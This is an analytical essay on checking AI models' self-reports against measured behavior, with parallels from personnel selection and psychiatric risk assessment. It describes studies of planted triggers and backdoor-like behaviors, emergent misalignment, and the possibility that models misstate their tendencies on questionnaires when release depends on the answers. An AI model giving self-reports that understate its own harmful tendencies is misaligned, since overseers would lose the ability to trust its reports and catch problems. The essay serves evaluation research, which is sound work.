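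An auditor who has only the published results can ask for the score on both halves, or rerun the final configuration on situations not used to choose it. The gap between the two scores estimates the inflation.

The developer may also have tuned the model on the benchmark, which an outside investigator can't easily find out. A company could train its model both to resist scripted objections to exam answers and to describe itself as firm. The model's self-report would then match its behavior on exam questions, but it might still give way in an argument about a business plan. Checking the same claim with a different kind of task would expose this.

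### When a model learns its own record

Leakage can make a model's reports about past tests accurate, because a model that has read its own results can repeat them. But these reports predict new behavior only as well as the results themselves do. If last month's rates correlate .5 with next month's, a model that has memorized last month's rates will also score .5. Anyone with the spreadsheet could make the same predictions, and the model may be unable to predict its behavior in situations the spreadsheet doesn't cover.

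Blandfort and Pawar tested this by fine-tuning four models on records of each model's own rate of agreement in many categories of item. The models then predicted this tendency much better, even in 40 categories that they hadn't trained on, so they had learned more than the rates they were trained on. The correlation between self-reports and measured rates rose from .46 to .93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −.17 to .72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the improvement didn't extend reliably to other behavior. On the pushback test, the correlation went from 0 to −.24 for Llama, from −.11 to −.34 for Gemma 4 31B, and from .06 to .29 for DeepSeek.

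They also fine-tuned four models, three of them the same as before, to predict properties of their own answers to single prompts, using about 30,000 examples. The models got much better at this task and barely changed at predicting their rates across situations:

| Model | Accuracy in predicting its own single answers, before → after | Average correlation of self-reports with measured rates, before → after |
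|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | .18 → .19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | .03 → −.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | .02 → .04 |

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer, and training only has to connect that information to a report. The processing of a single prompt doesn't contain a rate across many situations, so training can only teach the model to associate a type of item with a number, and that association doesn't carry over to other types. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

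Training on the record also changed the behavior it described. On average, the trained tendency shifted about six times as much in Llama as in DeepSeek. In a separate test for demographic bias, self-reports became more accurate partly because training made the models behave more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict. An investigator who trains a model on its own record therefore has to measure its behavior again before scoring its reports.

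### Why failure is more informative than agreement

All five routes can produce agreement, and only text about an intended character regularly pushes toward disagreement. Fitting after the fact also favors agreement, at least when the investigator hopes to find it. A check against past behavior that fails despite these tendencies can therefore be good evidence against the self-report.

The argument can be made exact. In a clean check, let $a$ be the probability of agreement if the model knows the behavior in question, and $b$ the probability if it doesn't. Suppose that leakage and fitting turn a proportion $\ell$ of would-be failures into agreement, whether or not the model has self-knowledge. A failure is then more likely from a model without self-knowledge by a factor of

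$$\frac{(1-b)(1-\ell)}{(1-a)(1-\ell)} = \frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

The leakage term cancels, so a failure counts for as much as it would in a clean check. For agreement, the corresponding factor in favor of self-knowledge is

$$\frac{1-(1-a)(1-\ell)}{1-(1-b)(1-\ell)},$$

which shrinks toward 1 as leakage grows. With $a = .90$ and $b = .05$, agreement in a clean check favors self-knowledge by 18 to 1. If leakage rescues 60 percent of failures, that falls to about 1.5 to 1, while a failure still counts about 9.5 to 1 against.

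All of this depends on $a$ being high, meaning that a model with real self-knowledge would usually pass. If the question is so poor that such a model would pass only 30 percent of the time, a failure counts only about 1.4 to 1 against self-knowledge. A failed check is therefore strong evidence only if the instrument (the question or questionnaire) and the criterion are good.

An instrument can fail because of the answers it permits. If a question offers only honesty and kindness, a model with no fixed preference between them must still pick one, and the resulting ranking is partly noise. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with a format that also permits "Equal Preference" and "Depends", and measures how well stated rankings of 16 values match revealed ones under each. The criterion can also fail by leaving out important parts of the behavior, which the National Research Council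 calls *criterion deficiency*. A model that correctly predicts how it treats real users will look wrong if the only test is a scripted objection to an exam answer.

### Two failed checks of questionnaire ratings

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a standard Big Five personality inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation to twelve instruction-tuned models, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (This is not the Han who led the contamination study.) The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. They decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, linked names from different social groups with good or bad words, rated their confidence in factual answers, and answered moral dilemmas again after a user had disagreed. Each model did everything 27 times, with varied opening prompts and sampling settings.

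About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in humans, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. For example, people who score high on self-regulation usually take fewer risks. Qwen3 235B was the only model that matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82 percent.

The investigators also told the models to adopt an agreeable character. Self-reported agreeableness sharply distinguished these runs from ordinary ones, but sycophancy hardly did. With one wording of the instruction, the coefficients were 3.95 for agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. With the other two, the effect on sycophancy was still small, though not always negligible.

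This counts against using personality inventories to predict how a model will act, but it is weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge. Critics object that the broad traits in such inventories are poorly suited to predicting behavior on specific tasks. The direction found in humans is also an odd standard, since a model's traits could relate to its behavior in a consistent but nonhuman pattern. Twenty-four percent of the links were significant, well above the 5 percent that chance would produce among independent runs, so some may be real. But an investigator who learns each link's direction only from the data is free to reverse the scoring to fit, which produces false agreement. Instruction tuning had also made the models' trait ratings 40 percent less variable, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

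In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) addressed the first of these objections by matching the statements to the behavior. They began with 260 questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, kept the 155 that could apply to giving advice, and rewrote them as claims about what the model recommends. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a claim about what the model would advise an upset person to do. From each claim they generated 16 situations in which a user asks for advice and must choose between two actions, one that fits the claim and one that contradicts it. Three people reviewed each situation, and 2,262 situations passed. To check the reviewers, the researchers shuffled the claims for 100 situations so that each was paired with the wrong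 claim, and the rejection rate rose from 8 percent to 87 percent.

Each of 25 models then rated its agreement with the claims and gave advice in the situations 20 times. The comparison used only situations where fewer than 70 percent of human raters agreed on the better action, because in the others a model might simply recommend what nearly everyone considers right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it than the others. Within a single model, a higher rating for a claim didn't reliably come with more of the matching advice, and for some traits it came with less.

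The result on impulsiveness is probably the weakest of these, though it is the most striking, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't predict any particular rate, and the share of impulsive recommendations depends on how tempting the writers made the impulsive option. The failures of ranking, across models and within them, don't have this problem. It is also hard to attribute them to an overly broad instrument, since each situation was based on the claim that the model had rated. The criterion is still fairly narrow, because the prompt required the models to recommend one action in at most two sentences, and they often hedge when they are free to. If a model would normally say "it depends", there may be little for it to know about what it chooses when forced.

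### Traits that investigators plant

When a model acquires a trait in ordinary training, an auditor can rarely rule out that some text described the trait. In a *planted-trait test*, investigators create the trait themselves by fine-tuning a model on examples of a behavior without ever describing it. They then ask the model about the behavior in a new conversation that contains no examples.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions and then asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" The answer was "Risk-seeking" (described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). In another of their experiments, a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure" (described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

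*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats three of these experiments on open models. With full fine-tuning, models showed awareness of the trait in 100 percent of answers for risky choices, 82 percent for insecure code, and about 70 percent for a game in which the model tries to make a user say a secret word. For comparison, when the investigators gave a model the internal change associated with one trait and asked about another, 10 to 22 percent of answers counted as aware.

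A model's self-reports might merely echo its training examples. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, might pick up the obvious label *insecure* without any connection to what it does. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests this by following a model through training as it learns to reply in French whenever a trigger appears. Echoed reports should appear as soon as the model has seen the data, but reports of the behavior stayed near zero until the model had largely learned it, and then rose above 50 percent.

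Random traits are a better answer to the objection, because a model can't guess them from common sense. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights for five attributes of some product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They trained a model only on the characters' choices between pairs of products, then asked it in a separate conversation to state the weights as numbers. The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated .82 with the true weights, but its stated weights correlated only .25 with the implied ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83.

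So a model can sometimes report a disposition that nobody described to it, even an arbitrary one. This weakens any claim that self-reports are always secondhand, and a check on ordinary traits can't easily provide such evidence.

A model that accurately reports a planted trait may still be unable to predict behavior that nobody trained in. Investigators plant a trait with hundreds or thousands of examples that all show it, then ask about that trait. The difference between a model's rates of giving way in law and in physics is a by-product of its whole training, and no set of examples isolated it. Models don't always report even planted traits accurately. In the same family of models, Atkinson and colleagues found that only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover accurate reports in the main comparison. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices but gave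 reports that correlated *negatively* with those choices. Most planted-trait tests are also checks against known behavior, because they compare the report with behavior that the investigators chose.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closest to testing self-reports about untrained behavior. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on narrow bad examples has the side effect of making it harmful in general. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then tried to reverse the damage with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts were and asked the models whether they were, for example, good or evil, or harmless or harmful.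 Across 15 model versions, self-assessment and harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. The training examples contained no insults or incitement to violence, so the models were reporting a change that went beyond the examples.

However, the models reported one broad change, and much of the correlation probably comes from the large differences between the original, damaged and repaired versions. The investigators note that a model may learn to describe itself as misaligned during the same training, without examining anything. Repairing the trivia models with correct answers lowered self-assessed harmfulness from .62 to .14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from .71 to .43. A developer who relied on the self-reports would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

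## Choosing between same-time and follow-up studies: evidence from personnel testing

An employer who wants to know whether a test predicts job performance can give it to current staff and correlate their scores with the performance records already on file. Alternatively, the employer can test applicants, hire some of them, and wait to see how they perform. Cronbach and Meehl distinguished these designs as concurrent and predictive. The concurrent study is much quicker and cheaper, but psychologists have argued for decades about whether the two designs produce the same results. A developer can similarly check a model's self-reports against its current behavior or wait and check them against its later behavior.

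### Why the designs might disagree

In *Concurrent and Predictive Validity Designs* (1981), Barrett, Phillips and Alexander examined four common criticisms of testing current staff. First, the sample leaves out people the employer rejected and people who have since left. Second, the remaining staff are more alike than the applicants were, which lowers correlations because a test can't easily separate people who barely differ. This is called *range restriction*. Third, current staff have less reason than applicants to make themselves look good, and may differ from them in age and background. Fourth, experience on the job may have changed their test scores.

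*The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) cites studies in which roughly 30 to 50 percent of applicants faked their answers to personality tests. It adds that personality can change after someone starts a new job, so a score from the application may go out of date.

Range restriction should lower the correlation among current staff, while faking and change over time should lower it among applicants. Experience could raise or lower the correlation among current staff, because it may enlarge the differences between employees or even them out. So it is hard to predict which design will give the higher correlation.

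### Correcting for range restriction

Let $r$ be the correlation between test and performance among the people an employer hired. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The estimated correlation among all applicants is then

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}.$$

If $r = .20$ and $u = 1.5$, the numerator is .30 and the denominator is $\sqrt{1.05}$, which gives about .29.

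The formula assumes that average performance rises in a straight line with test score, and that performance scatters equally around the line at every score. Hiring on the test then changes neither the line nor the scatter. The part of performance predicted by the test has a standard deviation $u$ times as large among all applicants as among those hired, and the rest varies equally in both groups. If the variance in performance among those hired is set to 1, the variance among all applicants is $r^2u^2$ from the predicted part plus $1 - r^2$ from the rest, which is the expression under the square root.

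The size of $u$ depends on how the employer hired. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculate that hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself shrinks the standard deviation of scores to .60 of its original size, so $u$ is 1.67. The correction would then raise a correlation of .20 to .32. If the employer instead hired the top half on an interview that correlates .50 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores would shrink only to about .92 of its original size, and the correction would raise .20 to .22. This second kind of restriction, called indirect, is the usual kind when an employer tries out a new test on existing staff.

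### What the comparisons found

Barrett, Phillips and Alexander concluded from the data available in 1981 that the four differences had little effect on the size of the correlation. *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984) cites as an example a 1968 comparison that found nearly identical correlations under the two designs for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of ability tests.

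Schmitt and colleagues then averaged the results of 99 articles from two journals. They separated predictive studies in which the employer ignored the test when hiring from those in which the employer used it:

| Design | Average correlation | Number of correlations | Total sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | .34 | 153 | 17,838 |
| Applicants, test not used for hiring | .30 | 99 | 90,552 |
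| Applicants, test used for hiring | .26 | 114 | 124,960 |

The studies of current staff gave the highest figure, the opposite of what range restriction alone would produce. The lowest figure comes from studies where the employer used the test to decide whom to hire, where restriction should be worst. A $u$ of only about 1.16 would explain the gap between .26 and .30. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that experience may widen the differences among current staff and so inflate their correlations.

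The averages are less reliable than their sample sizes suggest. Schmitt and colleagues weighted each correlation by its sample size, and a single sample of 68,616 people makes up three quarters of the people in the middle row. The studies also covered different tests, jobs and measures of performance, so the rows differ in more than design. When Schmitt and colleagues correlated the type of design with the size of the result, the strongest correlation was −.17, for studies that used the test for hiring. Type of design therefore accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in results.

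Fine (2025), in *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?*, avoided the problem of mixed tests by using the same test and the same performance measure for both groups. The participants were existing customers and applicants at two financial institutions, not employees, with samples of 2,942 and 2,880. The applicants showed signs of presenting themselves favorably, but the correlations between test scores and performance did not differ significantly between the groups. If each sample was split evenly between customers and applicants, a study of this size could miss a difference of about .07 between the correlations. Saul Fine founded and runs Innovative Assessments, a financial technology company, according to a Risk.net profile, and so may have a commercial interest in the result.

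The closest human parallel to an AI self-report is probably a questionnaire on which people rate their own conscientiousness. Watrin and colleagues collected 102 samples that compared such ratings with a supervisor's judgment of job performance. The average correlation was .18 in same-time studies and .15 in follow-up studies. It was .18 for current staff and .14 for applicants. Neither difference was statistically significant. But only about 12 percent of the studies followed real applicants over time, so the comparison is weakest for the situation in which employers use the questionnaires.

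Tests of honesty give more reason for doubt. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) separated the effect of waiting from the effect of being an applicant by including studies that tested current staff and collected performance ratings later. After statistical corrections, the correlation with supervisors' ratings was .37 for current staff rated at about the same time, .26 for current staff rated later, and .41 for applicants rated later. Waiting may therefore have lowered the correlation, but being an applicant doesn't seem to have lowered it. However, the .26 is an average of 20 widely varying results and could easily be inaccurate. For all measures of job performance together, Ones and colleagues found correlations of .37 in concurrent studies and .31 in predictive ones when they weighted studies by size, but .23 and .43 when they weighted them equally,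 and they called the comparison inconclusive. For theft, absence and other misconduct, they concluded that concurrent studies may overestimate how well a test predicts.

The choice of criterion can matter far more than the timing. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) found a corrected correlation of .42 between honesty tests and misconduct that people reported themselves, but only .15 with misconduct in employee records and .11 with misconduct that others reported. According to Watrin and colleagues, concurrent designs in the same study gave .19 and predictive designs gave .17. Likewise, a developer who checks a model's statements against each other could find much better agreement than a check against its behavior would show, even if the statements were collected six months apart.

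The similarity of the two designs also doesn't make post hoc fitting safer. Where appropriate, Schmitt and colleagues recorded correlations that the original researchers had confirmed on a separate sample or adjusted for fitting. Kurtz's inkblot signs would have failed on new managers even if Kurtz had collected all the data in one week.

### The dispute over corrections

The correction needs the spread of scores among applicants, which most published studies don't report. Meta-analysts, who statistically combine the results of many studies, therefore often took $u$ from the few studies that did and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues object that the reported figures come almost entirely from predictive studies, where the employer may have hired on the test. Most of the other studies tested staff whom the employer had hired in some other way. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation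 above about .50 between two different hiring methods, so they argue that the right correction for concurrent studies is usually below 10 percent.

They admit that they had used and taught the old approach. Revising it lowered the estimated average validity of most hiring methods by .10 to .20. The estimate for cognitive ability tests fell from .51, the figure in an influential 1998 summary, to .31, below the .42 for structured interviews. An article published by SIOP sums up the advice as "when in doubt, don't correct."

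*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the argument and described settings in which restriction among current staff would be substantial. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied that they consider such settings uncommon, and that they do favor correction when the information about applicants exists. Other critics point out that employers often re-examine a test they already use for hiring, in which case current staff got their jobs partly through that test.

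Some critics also argue that concurrent and predictive studies must have similar restriction because they give similar correlations. This inference seems weak, because faking could lower the correlations among applicants while restriction lowers them among staff. Fine's result is a reason for caution about correcting for restriction, since the usual corrections to the figures for existing customers would probably have overestimated the correlation among applicants. But that result comes from two institutions and doesn't settle how much restriction there is in a typical workplace. The parties mostly disagree about what to assume when nobody recorded the applicants' scores.

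### Released models as survivors

Developers retrain or discard versions of a model that do badly in safety tests, so the models they release have already been selected, much like current staff. Suppose self-reported and measured rates of giving way correlate at .50 across all candidate versions. If the developer releases only the half that give way least, the correlation among released models falls to about .33, assuming the rates are roughly normally distributed. An outside investigator would then underestimate how informative self-reports had been among the candidates.

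The personnel formula assumes selection on the test, but here the developer selects on behavior. The formula still works if $u$ is the ratio of the spreads in *behavior*. Using the spreads in self-reports instead would correct the .33 only to about .36. No correction helps much if the released models almost never misbehave in tests, because their behavior then hardly varies.

Because a model can be copied and rerun, a developer that kept the rejected versions can put them through the same tests and compute the correlation across all candidates. This is much better than correcting the correlation. Employers don't have this option because they can't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Outside investigators usually see only the released models, so they depend on the developer to run these tests or to publish the spread among the candidates.

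When the correlation is across situations within one model, as in the pushback example, the investigator chooses how widely the situations vary. Adding a few topics on which almost any model gives way, and a few on which almost none does, will raise the correlation even if the model's self-reports are no more accurate for the topics in between. By the same formula, doubling the spread raises a correlation of .20 to about .38. The situations should therefore vary about as much as those the model will meet in use.

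### Answers that affect release

A model may answer differently if its answer could affect whether the developer releases it. Han, Song and colleagues found that models can aim for a questionnaire score when told to, so they at least have the ability that faking requires.

The agreement between same-time and follow-up studies in personnel research is only partly reassuring about this, because it concerns correlation and not calibration. Faking that shifts every score equally doesn't matter to an employer who only wants to rank applicants, but it does matter to a developer who needs to know how high the rates are.

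If some versions understate their rates more than others, their ranking becomes less accurate too. Watrin and colleagues give the example of 100 applicants for three jobs, in which three applicants fake and get the jobs. The average score hardly changes, but everyone hired has an invalid score. Similarly, a developer that produced many versions and released the one with the most reassuring self-report would risk choosing one whose self-report was invalid.

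Because a model can be copied, an investigator can test directly whether the stated purpose of the questions affects its answers. The investigator can tell one copy that its answers will help decide whether the model is released, tell another that they are for a routine log, and compare both sets of answers with the same measured behavior. If the answers differ, the stated purpose matters, but matching answers don't rule out an effect, because the model may have believed neither statement.

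### What waiting adds for a model

Unlike people, a saved copy of a model run without memory of earlier conversations does not gain experience or change between a test and a follow-up. If the investigator keeps that copy and its settings fixed and draws new tasks from the same source, a follow-up in six months should give the same result as one this afternoon, apart from chance. A same-time study is then enough, provided the investigator fixes the predictions and scoring first.

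A company may update the model or give it new tools, and users may bring different problems. A developer whose claim covers these changes needs a follow-up study that includes them. Testing the original version on the original tasks later would take just as long and reveal very little.

It will be hard to show that the two designs agree for AI models in general, because there are so few independent models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as that between .34 and .30, a researcher would need about 6,200 people in each design. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, and Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25. Models from the same company also tend to share training data and methods, so 25 models may provide less information than 25 unrelated people. Running one model 6,000 times gives a precise estimate of that model's behavior but does not increase the number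 of models in the sample.

An investigator can still compare the designs within a single model by collecting one set of predictions for the 57 exam subjects, measuring the rates now, and measuring them again after an update. Because the predictions and subjects stay the same, the change in correlation shows how much better or worse that model's self-reports predict its rates after that update.

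## Planning the follow-up: lessons from clinical risk assessment

Psychiatric hospitals and courts use structured instruments to estimate whether a patient will become violent, and researchers have followed up these predictions for decades. Developers will face some of the same problems when they check a model's self-reports over time. The outcome is often rare, the people who make a forecast sometimes also record the result, and staff act on a worrying forecast before anyone can see whether it was right.

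### Measuring how well an instrument ranks patients

Most of these studies report one figure for accuracy, the *area under the curve* (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who became violent had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Suppose two violent patients scored 4 and 2, and three nonviolent patients scored 3, 1 and 0. The violent patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or .83. Guessing gives .5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

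The curve in the name comes from moving the cutoff for "high risk" through every possible score. At each cutoff, *sensitivity* is the share of violent patients the instrument flags, and *specificity* is the share of nonviolent patients it doesn't flag. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of nonviolent patients the instrument wrongly flags.

An investigator can compute an AUC for AI self-reports by sorting situations into two groups, such as exam subjects in which the model gives in more than 30 percent of the time and all other subjects.

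### From the development sample to another hospital

Designers build an instrument on a *development sample*, a group of patients whose later behavior they already know. The ICT-CF is a set of decision trees that takes less than 15 minutes to complete. Its designers built it from data on 900 patients and 106 possible risk factors, and its AUC in that sample was .80. As Kurtz's inkblot signs showed, much of an instrument's accuracy in its development sample can come from fitting it to that sample.

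Researchers may next try the finished instrument on old hospital files. A rater scores each patient using only what staff knew by a certain date, such as two weeks after admission, without knowing what happened later. Someone else collects the violent incidents from the records. Researchers often call this design *pseudo-prospective*, because the rater is in roughly the same position as a forecaster. It saves years of waiting, but the rater depends on what staff happened to write down. It also can't recover a patient's own prediction if nobody asked for one at the time. With an AI model, an investigator can still question a saved copy and get its forecasts of behavior already in the logs, without showing it the outcomes.

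In a true follow-up, raters assess patients now and record what the patients do afterwards. The most demanding step is *independent validation*, in which a team that did not help design the instrument applies it unchanged at another site. This can expose fitting and can also show that the instrument depends on the original hospital's patients or record-keeping. *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* (Skeem, Manchak and colleagues, 2013) tested the ICT-CF on new patients and reported an AUC of .59 for serious violence. These patients were a narrower group than the original 900, so fitting may explain only part of the drop.

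### One checklist tested both ways

The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for violence risk (SAPROF) is a checklist of 17 factors that may make a patient less likely to be violent, such as self-control, work and a social network. A rater scores each from 0 to 2. Two studies in secure hospitals tested it over about six months and compared it with the HCR-20, a widely used checklist of risk factors.

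*Strength-based assessment for future violence risk* (Kashiwagi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2018) used the files of patients admitted to a forensic hospital in Tokyo between 2008 and 2012. A psychiatrist scored the SAPROF from court-related reports and the first two weeks of clinical notes. Other researchers searched the electronic records for assaults, sexual offenses and deliberate destruction of property.

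In *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm*, Abidin, Davoren and colleagues (2013) assessed almost every patient in a forensic hospital in Dublin in the spring of 2010 and then followed them over time. A trainee psychiatrist scored the SAPROF after interviewing the patients, reading their notes and talking to staff. The outcome was any actual, attempted or threatened harm to others.

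| | Kashiwagi and colleagues (old files) | Abidin and colleagues (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 95, recently admitted | 98, in the hospital for about 7 years on average |
| Person collecting the outcomes | Researchers who had not seen the ratings | The trainee who had made the SAPROF ratings |
| Violent patients | 11 | 13 |
| AUC of the SAPROF (95% interval) | .87 (.79 to .95) | .85 (.72 to .97) |
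| AUC of the HCR-20 (95% interval) | .79 (.69 to .90) | .87 (.78 to .96) |

The SAPROF did about equally well in both studies, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a sizable difference. The follow-up was also not clearly the better study. Its rater, a trainee, knew the SAPROF scores when collecting the incidents, which risks criterion contamination. This probably had a limited effect, since the trainee worked from forms and logs that nursing staff had filled in. The Tokyo study was better blinded, but it excluded 25 patients because they went home within a year. Its AUC therefore describes a group that a clinician couldn't have identified at admission.

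Neither result guarantees that the checklist will work after patients leave. Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, followed 409 patients from secure units in England and Wales for 12 months and could not validate either the SAPROF or the third version of the HCR-20. However, Burghart, de Ruiter and colleagues, in *The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for Violence Risk (SAPROF)*, pooled the available studies and found that the checklist predicts the absence of violence, both inside institutions and after discharge. The negative British result is therefore not typical, but it came from a sample four times as large as the one in either hospital study.

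### Who ran the study

Comparing two studies can't separate the effect of design from the differences between two hospitals. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) covers 104 samples, with nine common instruments and 30,165 people. The design was prospective in 46 samples and retrospective in 53. The paper measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that the instrument had flagged a person who later offended, divided by the odds that it had flagged a person who did not.

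The diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 when one of the instrument's designers was an author of the study and 3.08 when none was. At a cutoff that flags 40 percent of the people who don't offend, those ratios correspond to flagging 81 percent and 67 percent of those who do. After accounting for authorship, Singh and colleagues detected no difference between prospective studies and the rest (*p* = .68).

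This does not show that the designs are equivalent, because the standard error allows odds ratios in prospective studies to be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.9 times those in other studies. The authorship effect is also uncertain, since only 12 samples came from designers and there was no clear effect when the analysis grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk. Part of the effect may have innocent causes, such as designers training raters better or using the instrument on the kind of people they built it for. But designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished.

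Even so, an outside team's result is probably worth more to someone judging an AI self-report than a second study by the people who wrote the question, regardless of design. A single study of old files can produce surprisingly good results. Kös, Bräunig and Hausam (2024), in *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients*, scored a ten-item screening tool from the files of 111 patients in Berlin, while students collected the outcomes. The AUC for violence in the three months after discharge was .94. Earlier studies of the tool had found AUCs of .68 to .80, and only .69 for violence after discharge among involuntarily admitted patients.

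### Asking patients about their own violence

The main result of the study by Skeem and colleagues concerns patients' predictions of their own behavior, the closest human parallel to AI self-reports. In 2002 and 2003, the researchers recruited 86 inpatients at high risk of violence from a large psychiatric hospital. All were between 18 and 40 and had both a mental disorder and a substance use disorder. The study excluded people with schizophrenia or current delusions.

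Interviewers began by discussing each patient's living situation, relationships, temper and recent violent incidents. They wanted patients to think of violence as a specific event that might happen, rather than as something bad they would of course avoid. Near the end, they defined violence as causing or trying to cause someone physical harm. They then asked patients how worried their therapist should be about violence over the next two months, on a scale from 0 (no concern) to 5. The average answer was 1.4. The interviewers also completed the ICT-CF and the Modified Screening Tool (MST), which counts up to five risk factors.

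Two months after discharge, the researchers interviewed 63 of the 86 patients again. They asked about eight kinds of aggressive behavior and checked treatment records. Ten patients had been seriously violent, meaning they had injured someone, committed a sexual assault, or used or threatened someone with a weapon. Twenty-three had committed some form of violence.

| Predictor | AUC, serious violence | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC, any violence |
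|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own rating | .74 | 50% | 78% | .69 |
| MST | .66 | 30% | 85% | .58 |
| ICT-CF | .59 | 40% | 60% | .63 |

Sensitivity and specificity are for serious violence, and a self-rating of 3 or more counts as a warning. Adding the patients' self-ratings to the two tools significantly improved the prediction, but the tools did not significantly improve on the self-ratings alone.

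So one question to the patient did at least as well as two instruments developed on 700 to 900 people each. But only ten patients were seriously violent. By a standard approximation, an AUC of .74 from a sample like this is compatible with a true value between about .55 and .93, and the difference between the self-ratings and the ICT-CF was not statistically significant (*p* = .13).

Range restriction also made the comparison somewhat unfair to the MST. It screens for patients who are young, free of thought disorder and abusing substances, and the researchers had chosen everyone in the study using much the same criteria. The self-rating was not restricted in this way.

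The patients supplied both the predictions and most of the outcome data, which is another concern. A patient who is frank about being dangerous may later be frank about a fight, and this would raise the agreement between predictions and outcomes. Skeem and colleagues reply that predicting an event doesn't seem to change how people later report it, but that doesn't address lasting differences in frankness between patients. Their better reply is that in earlier research, friends and relatives revealed only about 4 percent more violence than patients had admitted. A developer can avoid the problem by counting behavior in transcripts instead of asking the model what it did.

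Skeem and colleagues doubt that a stranger who asked the question would get equally accurate answers. They also don't know whether patients would be as open if a high rating meant a longer stay. They cite a study in which prisoners admitted to about as much past crime when they thought their answers would affect their release as when they thought the answers were only for research. That is mildly reassuring, but the study covered only reports of past crime, which differ from predictions of future crime.

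### Later studies of self-ratings

A larger Dutch study gave a more modest result. van den Brink, Troquete and colleagues (2015), in *Risk assessment by client and case manager for shared decision making*, asked outpatients in forensic care to pick their most important risk factors and strengths from a list and rate from 0 to 10 how well they were doing on each. Case managers assessed the same people separately. There were 175 six-month follow-ups, and in 34 of them the client committed at least one violent or criminal act. Three experts who had not seen the assessments decided which incidents counted.

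The AUC was .62 for the clients' ratings of their risk factors, .65 for their ratings of their strengths, and .62 for the case managers' overall estimate of violence risk. A model combining all three reached .70. The researchers chose that model by dropping weaker predictors using the same 175 follow-ups they tested it on, so the .70 is probably a little too high. Still, the clients seem to have known something that their case managers didn't. Clients and case managers hardly agreed on which factors mattered. When a case manager picked a risk factor, the client had picked it too only 28 percent of the time.

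In a Norwegian pilot study, *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*, Roaldset, Gustavsen and colleagues (2023) added an item on the adolescent's or parents' own view of the risk to a screening form for an emergency ward. Of 67 young patients, 11 were violent or made threats during their stay. The new item predicted violence or threats on its own, but narrowly missed significance after adjustment for age and sex (*p* = .053). Adding it to the ten older items did not improve the AUC, which went from .787 to .783. This was a poor test of self-knowledge because staff filled in the item, it mixed the views of patients and parents, and raters agreed only weakly on how to score it.

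Some work on patients' views doesn't test prediction. In *Self-Rating Recovery in Forensic Settings*, Synnott, Rock and colleagues (2022) found correlations of .47 and .37 between patients' and staff's ratings of the patients' progress and recovery. Staff opinion is a different criterion from later behavior, and a patient who disagrees with staff may be right.

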